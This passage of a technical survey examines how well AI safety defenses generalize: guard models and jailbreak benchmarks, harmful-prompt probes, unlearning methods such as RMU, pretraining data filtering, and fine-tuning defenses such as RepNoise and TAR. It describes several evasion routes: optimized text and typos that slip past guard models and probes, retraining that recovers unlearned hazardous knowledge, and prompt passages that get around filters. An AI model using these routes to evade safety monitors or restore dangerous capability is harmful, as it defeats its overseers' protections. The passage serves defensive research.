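Young suggests that the models overfit to the public benchmarks, possibly because they had trained on the same prompts (contamination). A model can also overfit without contamination, by learning the typical style of public jailbreaks from similar examples. The results fit either explanation, and Young accepts that the results can't prove contamination.

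The new prompts were also harder because they hid the harm in a plausible professional context, while public prompts tend to state it openly. When Golchin and Wetter disguised public prompts in a similar way, chat models failed on most of them, and contamination isn't needed to explain that result. The comparison lacks a third set of prompts that are newly written but state the harm openly. If Qwen3Guard-8B did well on those, the disguise would be the likely cause of its failures, and if it did badly, contamination would be more likely.

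Some of the labels are debatable too. Only ten of the 145 new prompts count as harmless, yet Young's examples include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and a customer's request for a late refund after a death in the family. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but there is no obvious reason for a guard model trained on a list of serious harms to flag a refund request.

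The small size of the new set matters less for Qwen3Guard-8B than for the other comparisons. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for 145 prompts. That is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard-8B's 57-point drop, but it is larger than Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's 6.5-point drop. The margin covers only random sampling error. Young wrote the prompts for the study, choosing kinds of attack that seemed likely to work, and several categories had just ten prompts. Another author's 145 prompts could have given quite different results.

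Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalize, and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best generalizer. This advice is risky if generalizing just means having a small gap between performance on seen and unseen data, because random guessing would have no gap. Granite-Guardian caught about half of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. In 11.1% of cases, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

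### Conversations and typing errors

Guard models sometimes do better when the input format changes. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of more than 100,000 examples based on over 150 real safety policies, covering areas such as finance, law and cybersecurity. Language models wrote pairs of safe and unsafe examples on the same topics, as single statements, instructions or conversations. The researchers scored guard models by F1, which combines the share of unsafe examples caught with the share of flags that are correct. Of the 14 models that scored well enough to compare, 12 did better on conversations than on single messages when the topic was code, and 13 did when it was cybersecurity.

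Kang and colleagues attribute this to the extra context in a conversation, including the model's replies. Chat models showed the opposite pattern in the Afrikaans and Kiswahili tests, giving more harmful answers when a request was spread over several messages. A guard model has the finished conversation as input, while a chat model has to respond to each message before the later ones arrive.

Differences in subject matter had larger effects. Meta's LlamaGuard 4 had an F1 score of 83.5 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on prompts that broke rules based on the EU AI Act. Some of this gap is a mismatch in policy rather than a failure to generalize, since a guard model can only be expected to enforce the rules it was trained on. Deliberate evasion caused failures even within a subject. When the researchers added text optimized for evasion to unsafe examples that five leading guard models had all caught,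 WildGuard missed 19.8% of them and the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian missed 92.8%.

A few typing errors can lower a probe's detection rate. David and colleagues made small changes to each test prompt, such as hitting a neighboring key or dropping a full stop, and altered 3.3 characters per prompt on average. At a false positive rate of 1%, their single-position probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUC fell by only about half a point, so a researcher who looked only at AUC would hardly have noticed the drop. Apart from the typing errors, the test prompts were in-distribution. A language model acting as judge found that the models still understood 94.6% of the altered prompts the same way, though that figure includes a test with much heavier errors.

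The probe failed because it read the model's internal state only at the last token of the message, and most of the typos were near the end. A typo rotates the state vector at the misspelled word by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect fades to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Probes that combine states from the whole message, a design Google DeepMind has developed for its Gemini models, lost half a point or less.

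Reading the whole message was less reliable when every second word contained a typo. Two designs that can give some parts of the message more weight lost about 4 points, one that averages over the whole message lost 17, and the single-position probe lost 7.

Adding typos to the training data reduced the single-position probe's loss from 12 points to 3.7. The researchers reduced the loss to 0.6 points with a different fix. They added about 30 tokens of fixed text after the user's message and trained the probe to read the end of that text, by which point the effect of the typos had faded. The system discards the added text before the model answers.

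The fixed text was less effective on datasets left out of training. It raised the probe's average detection there from 38.9% to 47.2% on prompts without added typos, but it didn't make the probe more resistant to typos, which lowered detection by 4.5 points with the fixed text and 3.5 points without it.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested what the added text should say. Wang and colleagues had found that language models classify overt prompts well when asked, even though probes on the same models fail. David and Fomin therefore added an instruction telling the model to begin its response by labeling the input malicious or benign. The probe reads the model's internal state at the end of this instruction, before the model writes anything.

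The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, using 13 datasets and leaving one out at a time. Nine of the datasets contain malicious prompts, and they compared each of these with the same pool of harmless prompts. The average AUC rose by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. AUC rose in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset.

Most of this gain came from asking for a classification, regardless of what the categories were called. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised AUC by 3.6 points for Llama and 2.7 for Gemma, while an unrelated fact about the ocean made almost no difference for Llama and added 1.3 points for Gemma. But the category names mattered at low false positive rates. At a 1% false positive rate, the instruction that used "malicious" and "benign" raised Llama's average detection rate by 19.6 points, while the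 one that used "A" and "B" lowered it by 8.4.

David and Fomin also have a partial explanation for Gemma's gain. For each source of attacks, they computed the direction from the average harmless state to the average malicious state. The average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.18 without added text and 0.90 with a classification instruction (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). With the instruction, a probe trained on some sources could therefore use nearly the same direction on a new one. In Llama and Qwen, a direction computed from the other sources already worked well on a new source without added text, so this doesn't explain Llama's gain.

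Many attacks still got through. The table gives the percentage of malicious prompts caught at a false positive rate of 1%, before and after adding the instruction with the real category names. Deepset contains prompt injections, and Mosscap contains attempts to make a model reveal a secret password.

| Left-out dataset | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Gemma, before | Gemma, after |
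|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 77.7 | 94.4 | 60.8 | 77.3 | 21.0 | 83.7 |
| HarmBench | 24.2 | 44.8 | 31.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 62.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 18.0 | 42.7 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 7.8 | 35.3 |
| Deepset | 5.9 | 30.5 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 11.8 | 21.7 |
| Mosscap | 4.9 | 31.6 | 14.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Average of all nine | 30.9 | 50.5 | 30.2 | 34.7 | 17.8 | 42.0 |

The best average is about half, and the probe on Qwen missed almost every password attack after the change. The results are strongest on AdvBench, whose overt requests are probably the easiest to recognize. David and Fomin don't claim to have closed the transfer gap or to have shown that the probe detects harmfulness itself. They tested only chat-style prompts, without tool calls, long conversations or text formatted as tables or code, so the method's value for agents is unknown. They also didn't test attackers who adapt to the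 probe. The jailbreaks in these datasets target chat models, so an attacker who could test prompts on the probe would probably evade it more often.

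## Unlearning tested on other questions, languages and retraining data

When a probe misses a harmful prompt, the model can still answer it. Unlearning would help if it actually removed the knowledge needed for the answer. To test whether it does, researchers have varied the test questions, the forget set and the data an attacker later uses to retrain the model.

### How RMU uses a forget set

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is the best-known method for removing hazardous knowledge. It comes from the WMDP paper by Li and colleagues, whose first version steered the model's internal states toward those of a novice. RMU steers them in a random direction instead. Its loss is

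L = average over x in D_forget of ‖M_new(x) − c·u‖² + α · average over x in D_retain of ‖M_new(x) − M_old(x)‖²

M(x) is again the model's internal state at one chosen layer, and u is a random vector whose length depends on c. Only the first term differs from the earlier version, and the second still protects the model's handling of other text. Since u is unrelated to biology, the later layers receive little usable information. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an unlearned model asked to continue a passage about vaccine research produced mostly line breaks and stray symbols.

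The second term is essential for preserving general knowledge. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) tested RMU on the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model with and without it. Without the term, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 63.7% to 25.8%, but accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU also fell, from 58.1% to 25.5%, which is about what random guessing would score. With the term, accuracy was 31.9% on the biology questions and 57.2% on MMLU.

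RMU uses the same target for every passage in the forget set, so the easiest way to reduce the loss may be to recognize the subject and disrupt everything about it. That would help RMU generalize to facts missing from the forget set, but it would also damage related harmless knowledge. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly criticizes RMU for perturbing the model's states without regard to the features in them.

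### WMDP as a proxy for two things

Most tests of RMU use WMDP's companion documents as a proxy for the knowledge to remove and its exam questions as a proxy for the danger that remains. The released test has 3,668 questions (*Exploration Hacking*, 2026), of which 1,273 are about biology (*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, 2025). The biology forget set has 24,453 documents.

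The two proxies could have the same gaps, since the same project produced both. If a dangerous topic is missing from both the documents and the questions, a model could keep everything it knows about that topic and still get an ideal score. The questions also measure only factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that real biological misuse may require other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools.

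Some of the questions can be answered without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore made two stricter versions. One drops the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. The other, which they call a cloze test, has 1,076 questions and scores the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

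In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write false versions of the forget-set documents and trained models on them. The models' scores often went up, although false biology shouldn't teach correct answers. The researchers suspect the text made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions.

A model can also score low on WMDP while retaining much of the knowledge the benchmark tests. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested a model protected by TAR, a fine-tuning defense that starts with an unlearning step. The model scored about 25% in the standard format, which compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. When the researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format, let it answer freely, and had GPT-4o or a person identify its choice, accuracy rose above 45%.

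A later version of the TAR model stayed near 25% in both formats, but it also gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as what microbiology is. A score at the level of guessing can therefore mean that the test failed to detect knowledge the model still has, or that the model can no longer handle the subject. A model that had lost only the dangerous facts might still score above 25% by using cues such as answer length.

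### Changing the form of the question

Zhong and colleagues tested whether unlearning carries over from answering questions to completing passages. They tried to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget the Harry Potter books. The books pose a copyright problem rather than a danger, but they allow a clean test of format. The table shows how much the model's output overlaps with the correct text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Lower is better in the two Harry Potter columns, and higher is better in the last.

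| Method | Harry Potter questions | Harry Potter passages | General passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 26.5 | 65.8 |
| NPO | 24.2 | 4.8 | 50.2 |
| SimNPO | 17.6 | 31.3 | 64.7 |
| Refusal training | 31.0 | 35.7 | 70.4 |
| FLAT | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| DUET | 4.3 | 7.1 | 55.3 |

NPO trains the model to make forget-set text less likely than the original model did, and SimNPO is a variant that drops the comparison with the original. SimNPO looks better than NPO on questions, but on passages NPO removes most of the overlap, while SimNPO leaves slightly more than the original model had. FLAT, which trains the model toward a template refusal, seems to forget almost perfectly in both formats, but it nearly destroys the model's ability to continue ordinary text. This damage shows only partly on general questions, where FLAT still scored 58.3, compared with 84.3 for the original model.

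DUET, Zhong and colleagues' own method, trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that is prompted to act as if it had never heard of the books. When they rewrote DUET's training questions as statements, overlap on Harry Potter passages fell from 7.1 to 1.6 and the score on general passages recovered to 67.2. As with refusals of past-tense requests, adding the new format to the training data fixed the failure in that format.

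Several questions in one prompt cause a different kind of failure. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, paired a question the model should have forgotten with one it should still answer. Their separability score is

SEPS = max(R − F, 0)

where R is how well the model answers the permitted questions in these mixed prompts and F is how well it answers the forgotten ones. A perfect model scores 1. They tested ten methods on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. When the model had to forget 1% of the data, the best method scored 0.28 and the five that don't train a particular reply scored below 0.04. One of those five had a score of 0.97 for forgetting when the questions came one at a time.

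Models trained by those five methods tended to answer everything badly once a forgotten topic appeared. Models trained to reply "I don't know" answered a forgotten question more accurately when another forgotten question followed it than when it came alone, which would help an attacker. Training on mixed prompts greatly improved separation, even in prompts with up to eight questions.

Attackers can also reword a question or build up to it over several messages. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes earlier work in which people jailbroke RMU with hand-written attacks, even though RMU had resisted many automated ones. In another case, changing the question format was enough to recover facts about the Harry Potter books from a model that had supposedly forgotten them.

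Translation might weaken unlearning for the same reason that it weakens refusals. RMU acts on internal states, so an English forget set could also cover a Korean passage about a virus if the passage produces similar states to its English version. But in their work on refusal, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts are often poorly separated outside English. If hazardous biology is also harder to distinguish in other languages, RMU would disrupt it less. A model that understands a language poorly may reveal little hazardous knowledge in it even without unlearning, so a fair test needs the original model's accuracy on the same translated questions.

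### Incomplete and rewritten forget sets

Wang and colleagues kept the test fixed and changed the forget set, which comes closer to testing the effect of an imperfect proxy. They altered WMDP's biology documents in several ways, ran RMU on each version and tested the resulting models on the ordinary questions. For one version, they hid 30% of the words at random. For another, the model itself rewrote every document while keeping its meaning. Two more versions were rewritten with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. The table gives accuracy in percent.

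| Forget set | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| Original documents | 32.3 | 56.9 |
| 30% of words hidden | 33.8 | 56.3 |
| Rewritten | 31.4 | 56.8 |
| Rewritten with watermark (KGW) | 31.3 | 56.9 |
| Rewritten with watermark (SynthID) | 32.2 | 56.8 |

Damaging the text barely weakened unlearning unless the researchers hid more than about 30% of the words or made the watermark so strong that the text became repetitive and ungrammatical. They also used a language model to pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity, and unlearning on those words alone worked about as well as unlearning on the full documents. RMU evidently depends more on technical vocabulary than on exact phrasing.

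These changes are much milder than the gaps a real proxy is likely to have. Rewriting preserves each document's facts by design, and a term hidden in one document probably appears in many others. A real forget set may lack whole topics. To test the effect of such a gap, researchers could remove every document about one of WMDP's six biology topics, unlearn on the rest, and question the model only about the missing topic, much as Fomin left out whole datasets when testing probes.

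Wang and colleagues also report that models unlearned on damaged documents got nearly the same questions wrong as models unlearned on undamaged ones, with an overlap of over 93%. They interpret this as evidence that the models forgot the same knowledge. But models that can no longer process the questions might also get the same ones wrong because they default to the same answer letter.

Deeb and Roger compared RMU with gradient difference, which trains the model to predict forget-set text badly and other text well. RMU did better when the forget set was related to the test questions but did not necessarily cover the same facts. They suggest that RMU generalizes more, which fits the idea that it disrupts a whole subject.

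### Relearning some facts and testing others

All the tests so far leave the unlearned model unchanged. An attacker with the weights can retrain it, and a simple way to test for this is to count the training steps needed to bring the forgotten answers back. The result is hard to interpret if the training data contains those answers, because the attacker may be teaching the model again instead of uncovering what it already knew. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing on facts that the attacker never supplies:

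1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into a training set T and a test set V.
4. Retrain the model on T and measure its accuracy on V.

Suppose V contains the founding year of the World Health Organization, and T contains only other events. Nothing in T reveals that the answer is 1948. If the model gives the right year after retraining, the information must have stayed in its weights. Retraining on T only undid a general tendency to withhold such answers. Formally, Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed if the unlearned weights carry no information about it:

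I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the answer and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They can't compute this directly, so they use accuracy on V as an approximation.

They applied three unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. The forget sets were passages of plain text, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. Each run retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157. The main measure was

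recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on historical dates, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. In the MMLU test, T and V came from different groups of subjects, so retraining on some subjects restored knowledge of others. On the historical dates, most of the knowledge was still recoverable even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%.

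A recovery rate of 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge the model recovered, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 60% on a four-option test, a model that knows nothing would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of about 42%. But the researchers checked that training on T doesn't teach a model the answers to V. They invented names with random birth years, then took a model that had never seen them and trained it on T. Its accuracy on V never exceeded 31.2%.

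This failure occurred even though there was no gap between proxy and real data. The forget set contained the facts that Deeb and Roger later tested, and the model still retained them. A better forget set wouldn't fix a method that hides knowledge without removing it.

The attacker may not need hazardous data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on its retain set, the material its developers had wanted it to remember, and its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions largely recovered. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, a method that trains a model so that its internal states on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones.

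Deeb and Roger's test can prove that knowledge remains in a model, but not that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. Deeb and Roger tried a milder version of this by training a model to hide the birthdays of some invented people while still giving those of others. Retraining quickly raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, so it can't measure the removal of a skill such as coding.

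Knowledge that a model gains in fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. When Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning to teach the model invented birthdays and then made it forget them, recovery was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though still high for RMU. Many unlearning studies use the TOFU benchmark, which also teaches the model its facts through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's result suggests that such studies may overstate how well the same methods would remove hazardous biology knowledge.

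TOFU does allow a comparison with a model that never learned the forgotten facts. *OFMU* (Asif and Amiri, 2025) reports forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the unlearned model and such a model. A value of 1 means the test can't distinguish them, and a value near zero means it clearly can. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, RMU scored 0.41 when it had to forget 1% of the data, but near zero at 5% and 10%, where general performance also fell from 0.62 to 0.03 or less. Asif and Amiri's own method maximizes the loss on the forget set first, then restores performance on everything else. Its forget quality was 0.44 at 1%, 0.14 at 5% and 0.42 at 10%, with general performance always above 0.6. RMU's results therefore depend heavily on how much it has to forget, which matters to a developer who adds documents to a forget set to cover more of a dangerous field.

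### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by never teaching it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing text about dangerous biology from the training data. Their filter has two stages:

- Llama 3.3 70B extracted key terms from the documents in WMDP's biology forget set. The filter flags any training document that contains at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage.
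- A small classifier reads the flagged documents and decides which to remove. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 documents, including examples of hazardous and ordinary biology labeled by experts.

The stronger version of the filter skips the classifier and removes everything the term list flags. The weaker version uses the classifier only in the final stage of training, where it removes 4.96% of documents instead of 9.36%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

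They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the biology forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia left their knowledge of dangerous biology unchanged. The table compares the two defenses across the tests.

| Test | Better defense |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Circuit breaking, slightly |
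| Cloze questions | Filtering, slightly |
| 16 worked examples in the prompt | Circuit breaking |
| Automated search for text that defeats the defense | Filtering, on average |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology or on Wikipedia | Filtering |
| Passage containing the answer in the prompt | Circuit breaking |
| Fine-tuning, then a passage containing the answer | Neither |

The defenses probably rank differently on multiple-choice and cloze questions because they impair the model in different ways. A filtered model lacks the facts but can still compare four options and choose the most plausible. Circuit breaking leaves the facts in the model but disrupts its processing of the whole subject, including its ability to weigh the options. Cloze questions never show the options together, so being able to compare them doesn't help. A study that used only one format could have ranked either defense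 higher, depending on the format.

Circuit breaking also disrupts the model's ability to use hazardous information in the prompt, which filtering leaves intact. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. An attacker who has the right papers can get around the filter. Models with both defenses resisted more of the attacks, but they didn't resist an attack that fine-tuned the model and then gave it a passage containing the answer.

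These experiments can't show whether a filter built from a proxy would miss the dangerous topics that the proxy leaves out, because the term list, the fine-tuning attack and the main test questions all came from WMDP. For a probe, this would be close to an in-distribution test. If a dangerous topic has its own vocabulary and no forget-set paper mentions it, the filter could let documents about it through. The models would then learn about it, and the WMDP questions might not reveal this.

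The filter is deliberately broad, though, which should reduce the risk. Terms such as "pathogen" flag a large amount of ordinary biology, so a paper on an unlisted virus would often contain two flagged terms anyway. The filter is more likely to miss documents in other languages and informal discussions that avoid technical terms. Using the classifier keeps more harmless text, but its decisions depend on which documents the experts labeled hazardous. A stronger test would use questions and fine-tuning data that another team wrote without consulting WMDP.

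Filtering also makes the attacker's choice of data matter more. Retraining on Wikipedia may be enough to restore knowledge that was only suppressed, but the attacker has to supply any facts the model never learned. Someone who already has detailed hazardous material has less need of the model.

### Targeting a distribution instead of a sample

Most unlearning methods treat the forget set as the thing to forget, although it is only a sample from a larger body of text. Distributional unlearning starts from the larger body. In a formulation that Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, take from earlier work by Allouah and colleagues, the developer wants to edit the training data so that its distribution p satisfies

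KL(p_forget ‖ p) ≥ a and KL(p_retain ‖ p) ≤ b

KL divergence measures how poorly one distribution matches another. The edited data must have a KL divergence of at least a from the unwanted text and at most b from the text worth keeping.

Mohanty and colleagues ask which forget-set examples to remove if the developer can remove only a fixed share. They score each example by

s(x) = log (p_forget(x) / p_retain(x))

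and remove those with the highest scores, which are common in unwanted text and rare elsewhere. They prove that this choice is optimal for both conditions when the true distributions are known. In practice, they estimate the score by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart from a language model's internal representations, much as Ben-David and colleagues did to estimate the distance between datasets. They also prove that a small error in the estimated scores and the cutoff causes only a limited loss.

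Their tests used toxic comments and newsgroup posts, not hazardous knowledge. In one, they started with a Qwen model trained on both wanted and unwanted newsgroup topics. They measured how much of the forget set each method needed to close half the perplexity gap between that model and one trained only on the wanted topics. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The table gives the percentage needed. A coreset is a subset chosen to represent the whole.

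| How the model unlearns | Random examples | Coreset | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the base model | 62 | 64 | 24 |
| NegGrad+ | 61 | 26 | 21 |
| SalUn | 40 | 35 | 36 |

The savings are large for retraining but small for SalUn, which works about as well with almost any subset. The success criterion was fairly loose, since it allowed perplexity on the wanted text to rise to 5.6 times its starting value.

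The larger problem for a defender with an incomplete proxy is that the method only ranks examples already in the forget set, so it makes better use of that set but doesn't find the dangerous documents missing from it. It also gives low scores to unwanted text that resembles wanted text. In biology, that could include dual-use papers that read like ordinary virology, and an attacker might value those papers most. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that treating all unwanted text as one distribution may be too coarse, because some harms are much worse than others.

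A developer could use the same classifier to score documents outside the forget set, as O'Brien and colleagues' filter does. The protection would then extend as far as the classifier generalizes, and the probes Fomin tested often generalized poorly to left-out datasets.

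## Fine-tuning defenses tested with a different harmful dataset

Many evaluations of fine-tuning defenses take their attack and defense examples from the same source, often BeaverTails. A real attacker may well train on different data.

### Four ways to represent a future attacker

The four loss templates that Zloczower and colleagues identified all start from the same alignment loss,

L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

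where θ is the model's weights, L_s is the loss on refusing harmful prompts and L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks. In the table, L_h is the loss on giving harmful answers, which an attacker tries to reduce. D_h is the defender's set of harmful examples and D_c a set of ordinary ones. R is a penalty, and α, β and λ set the importance of each term.

| Template | Loss before release | Stand-in for the attacker | Examples |
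|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λL_c(θ) | Any disturbance δ within a limit Δ | Vaccine, VAA |
| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR(θ; D_h) | The model's internal states on harmful text | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack with D_h | A short training run | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c) | A link between learning harm and losing ability | SEAM, SDD |

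All four templates use proxy data in L_s, which trains the model to refuse the defender's prompts. That may be the only place the robust-basin template uses it. Vaccine's disturbances, for example, don't have to imitate any particular harmful dataset. VAA depends more on proxy data because it runs a trial harmful fine-tuning to find which prompts the model stops refusing, then gives those more weight.

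The look-ahead defenses use proxy data to simulate the attack. Booster takes a single training step on harmful examples and penalizes any fall in L_h. TAR simulates attacks of many steps and adjusts the starting weights so that, at points along the simulated run, the model stays as uncertain as possible about harmful answers or still favors refusals. CTRAP takes one harmful step and then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token, so that a successful attack leaves the model useless.

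SEAM, a coupling trap, trains the model so that the gradient on harmful examples opposes the gradient on ordinary ones. Each fine-tuning step toward harmful answers should then make the model worse at ordinary tasks. But SEAM trains this opposition on the defender's harmful dataset, D_h, and an attacker's examples may produce a different gradient.

### RepNoise inside and outside BeaverTails

RepNoise shows most clearly how much can depend on the proxy dataset. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, trained it on harmful questions that each had two answers, one harmful and one safe. Its loss has three parts:

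L = ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

The stability term is the ordinary prediction loss on the safe answers. The ascent term is the same loss on the harmful answers, but it is subtracted, so training raises it and the model becomes worse at producing them. The noise term measures the difference between the model's internal states on harmful answers and random noise at each layer, and training shrinks that difference. The safe and harmful answers share the same question, so the method leaves the question out of the ascent and noise terms.

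The noise term provides most of the protection. With only the other two terms, an attack with 10,000 harmful examples raised the harmfulness score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to at least 0.70, about as high as with no defense. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is the average output of a classifier trained on BeaverTails. With all three terms, it stayed at 0.13 or below.

Those figures come from a best case in which the defender and the attacker used the same examples. Rosati and colleagues then withheld five of BeaverTails' 14 harm categories from the defense and attacked with 1,000 examples from the withheld categories. After an attack with crime examples, the defended model scored 0.08 at the lowest learning rate and 0.13 at the highest, compared with 0.49 and 0.77 for the undefended model. Across the withheld categories, the defended model never scored above 0.14, while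 the undefended model scored between 0.40 and 0.81.

This is good evidence that RepNoise doesn't depend on having seen a particular topic. But the withheld examples also came from BeaverTails, where a single model, Alpaca-7B, wrote the harmful answers, so they shared the source and style of the examples used to train the defense.

Rosati and colleagues attacked the defended model with 100 questions from HEx-PHI, which differ from BeaverTails in origin and format and include some new categories, such as malware. HEx-PHI has no answers, so the researchers generated them with a Llama model they had already made harmful, then checked them by hand. The attack raised the defended model's harmfulness score to 0.74, whereas the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples left it at 0.06.

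The contrast is hard to interpret because the paper gives no score for an undefended model under either attack. In a similar test elsewhere in the paper, 100 BeaverTails examples raised the undefended model's score only from 0.04 to 0.06. The BeaverTails attack may therefore have been too weak to need a defense.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence because it changed the defense data and kept the attack the same. Rosati and colleagues continued the RepNoise training on 230 other HEx-PHI questions, and the HEx-PHI attack then produced a harmfulness score of only 0.01. This suggests that the defense had failed because its training data lacked HEx-PHI questions. But the extra training also used a learning rate 15 times higher than before, which could have lowered the score by damaging the model. The researchers don't report whether the model still wrote fluent text.

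They also tested a second task, in which the model continues a toxic piece of text instead of answering a question. The Perspective API, a toxicity detector, scores the continuation. The table gives scores after attacks at three learning rates.

| Defense data | Attack data | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Toxic text | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Toxic text | Toxic text | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
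| BeaverTails | Toxic text | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| None | BeaverTails | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Toxic text | BeaverTails | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

A defense trained on BeaverTails did almost nothing against fine-tuning on toxic text, and at the lowest learning rate the defended model did worse than the undefended one. A defense trained on only 351 toxic-text examples partially protected against BeaverTails attacks, stopping the weakest attack completely and reducing the effect of the middle one.

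In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues say the failure across tasks is unsurprising and not a major limitation, and they advise defenders to collect samples from every domain they want to block. They are more pessimistic in their limitations section, where they accept that defenders are unlikely to have samples that overlap much with the attacker's.

### Image models and one change at a time

In their immunization study, Li and colleagues changed one of the attacker's choices at a time, mostly with image models, where two people can easily collect different pictures of the same thing. They measure protection with the similarity gap ratio:

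SGR = 100 × (U(M) − U(M_def)) / U(M)

M is the undefended model, M_def is the defended one, and U is how well a model performs the forbidden task after an attacker has trained it. If the attack brings the undefended model to 30% accuracy and the defended model to 24%, the ratio is 20, meaning the defense reduced the attacker's performance by a fifth. A ratio of zero means no protection, and a negative ratio means the defended model learned the task better than the undefended one. Because the undefended model goes through the same attack, the ratio includes a baseline that the simple transfer gap lacks.

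In one set of tests, the forbidden task was to imitate an artist's style with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The defender's 20 pictures for each artist came from version 1.4. Li and colleagues replaced them with 20 pictures made by the newer SDXL from the same prompt. In a separate test, they kept the original pictures but replaced the artist's name in the captions with a description of the style. The table gives the ratio for two defenses, averaged over five artists.

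| What the attacker changed | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Random noise added to the pictures | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| Pictures from another generator | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Captions without the artist's name | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | 3.5 | 9.2 |

New pictures removed about a third of IMMA's protection and somewhat less of CLAMP's. For some artists the change was within the variation between random seeds, but the ratio fell for all five artists under both defenses. Neither defense gave much protection to begin with, since even an attacker who matched the defender's assumptions kept at least 70% of the undefended performance on average. A higher learning rate weakened the defenses more than either change of data did.

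IMMA lost over half its protection when the captions changed, and the researchers found a likely reason in the model's weights. Immunization had amplified the model's response to the protected artist's name by a factor of 58 to 111, compared with 11 to 15 for other artists' names. The defense apparently depended largely on the name, which appeared in all the defender's captions, and much less on the style. This looks like what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut.

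A defender who expects varied captions can immunize on several of them. Li and colleagues tried this with five prompts per artist, but the average ratio under name-free captions barely changed, at 8.8 compared with 9.1 for the single prompt. All five prompts contained the artist's name ("a painting by", "an oil painting by" and so on), so they varied only the part of the caption that didn't matter. Adding variety can fail to help when the defender doesn't know which cue the defense relies on, but the result doesn't show that immunizing on style descriptions would fail.

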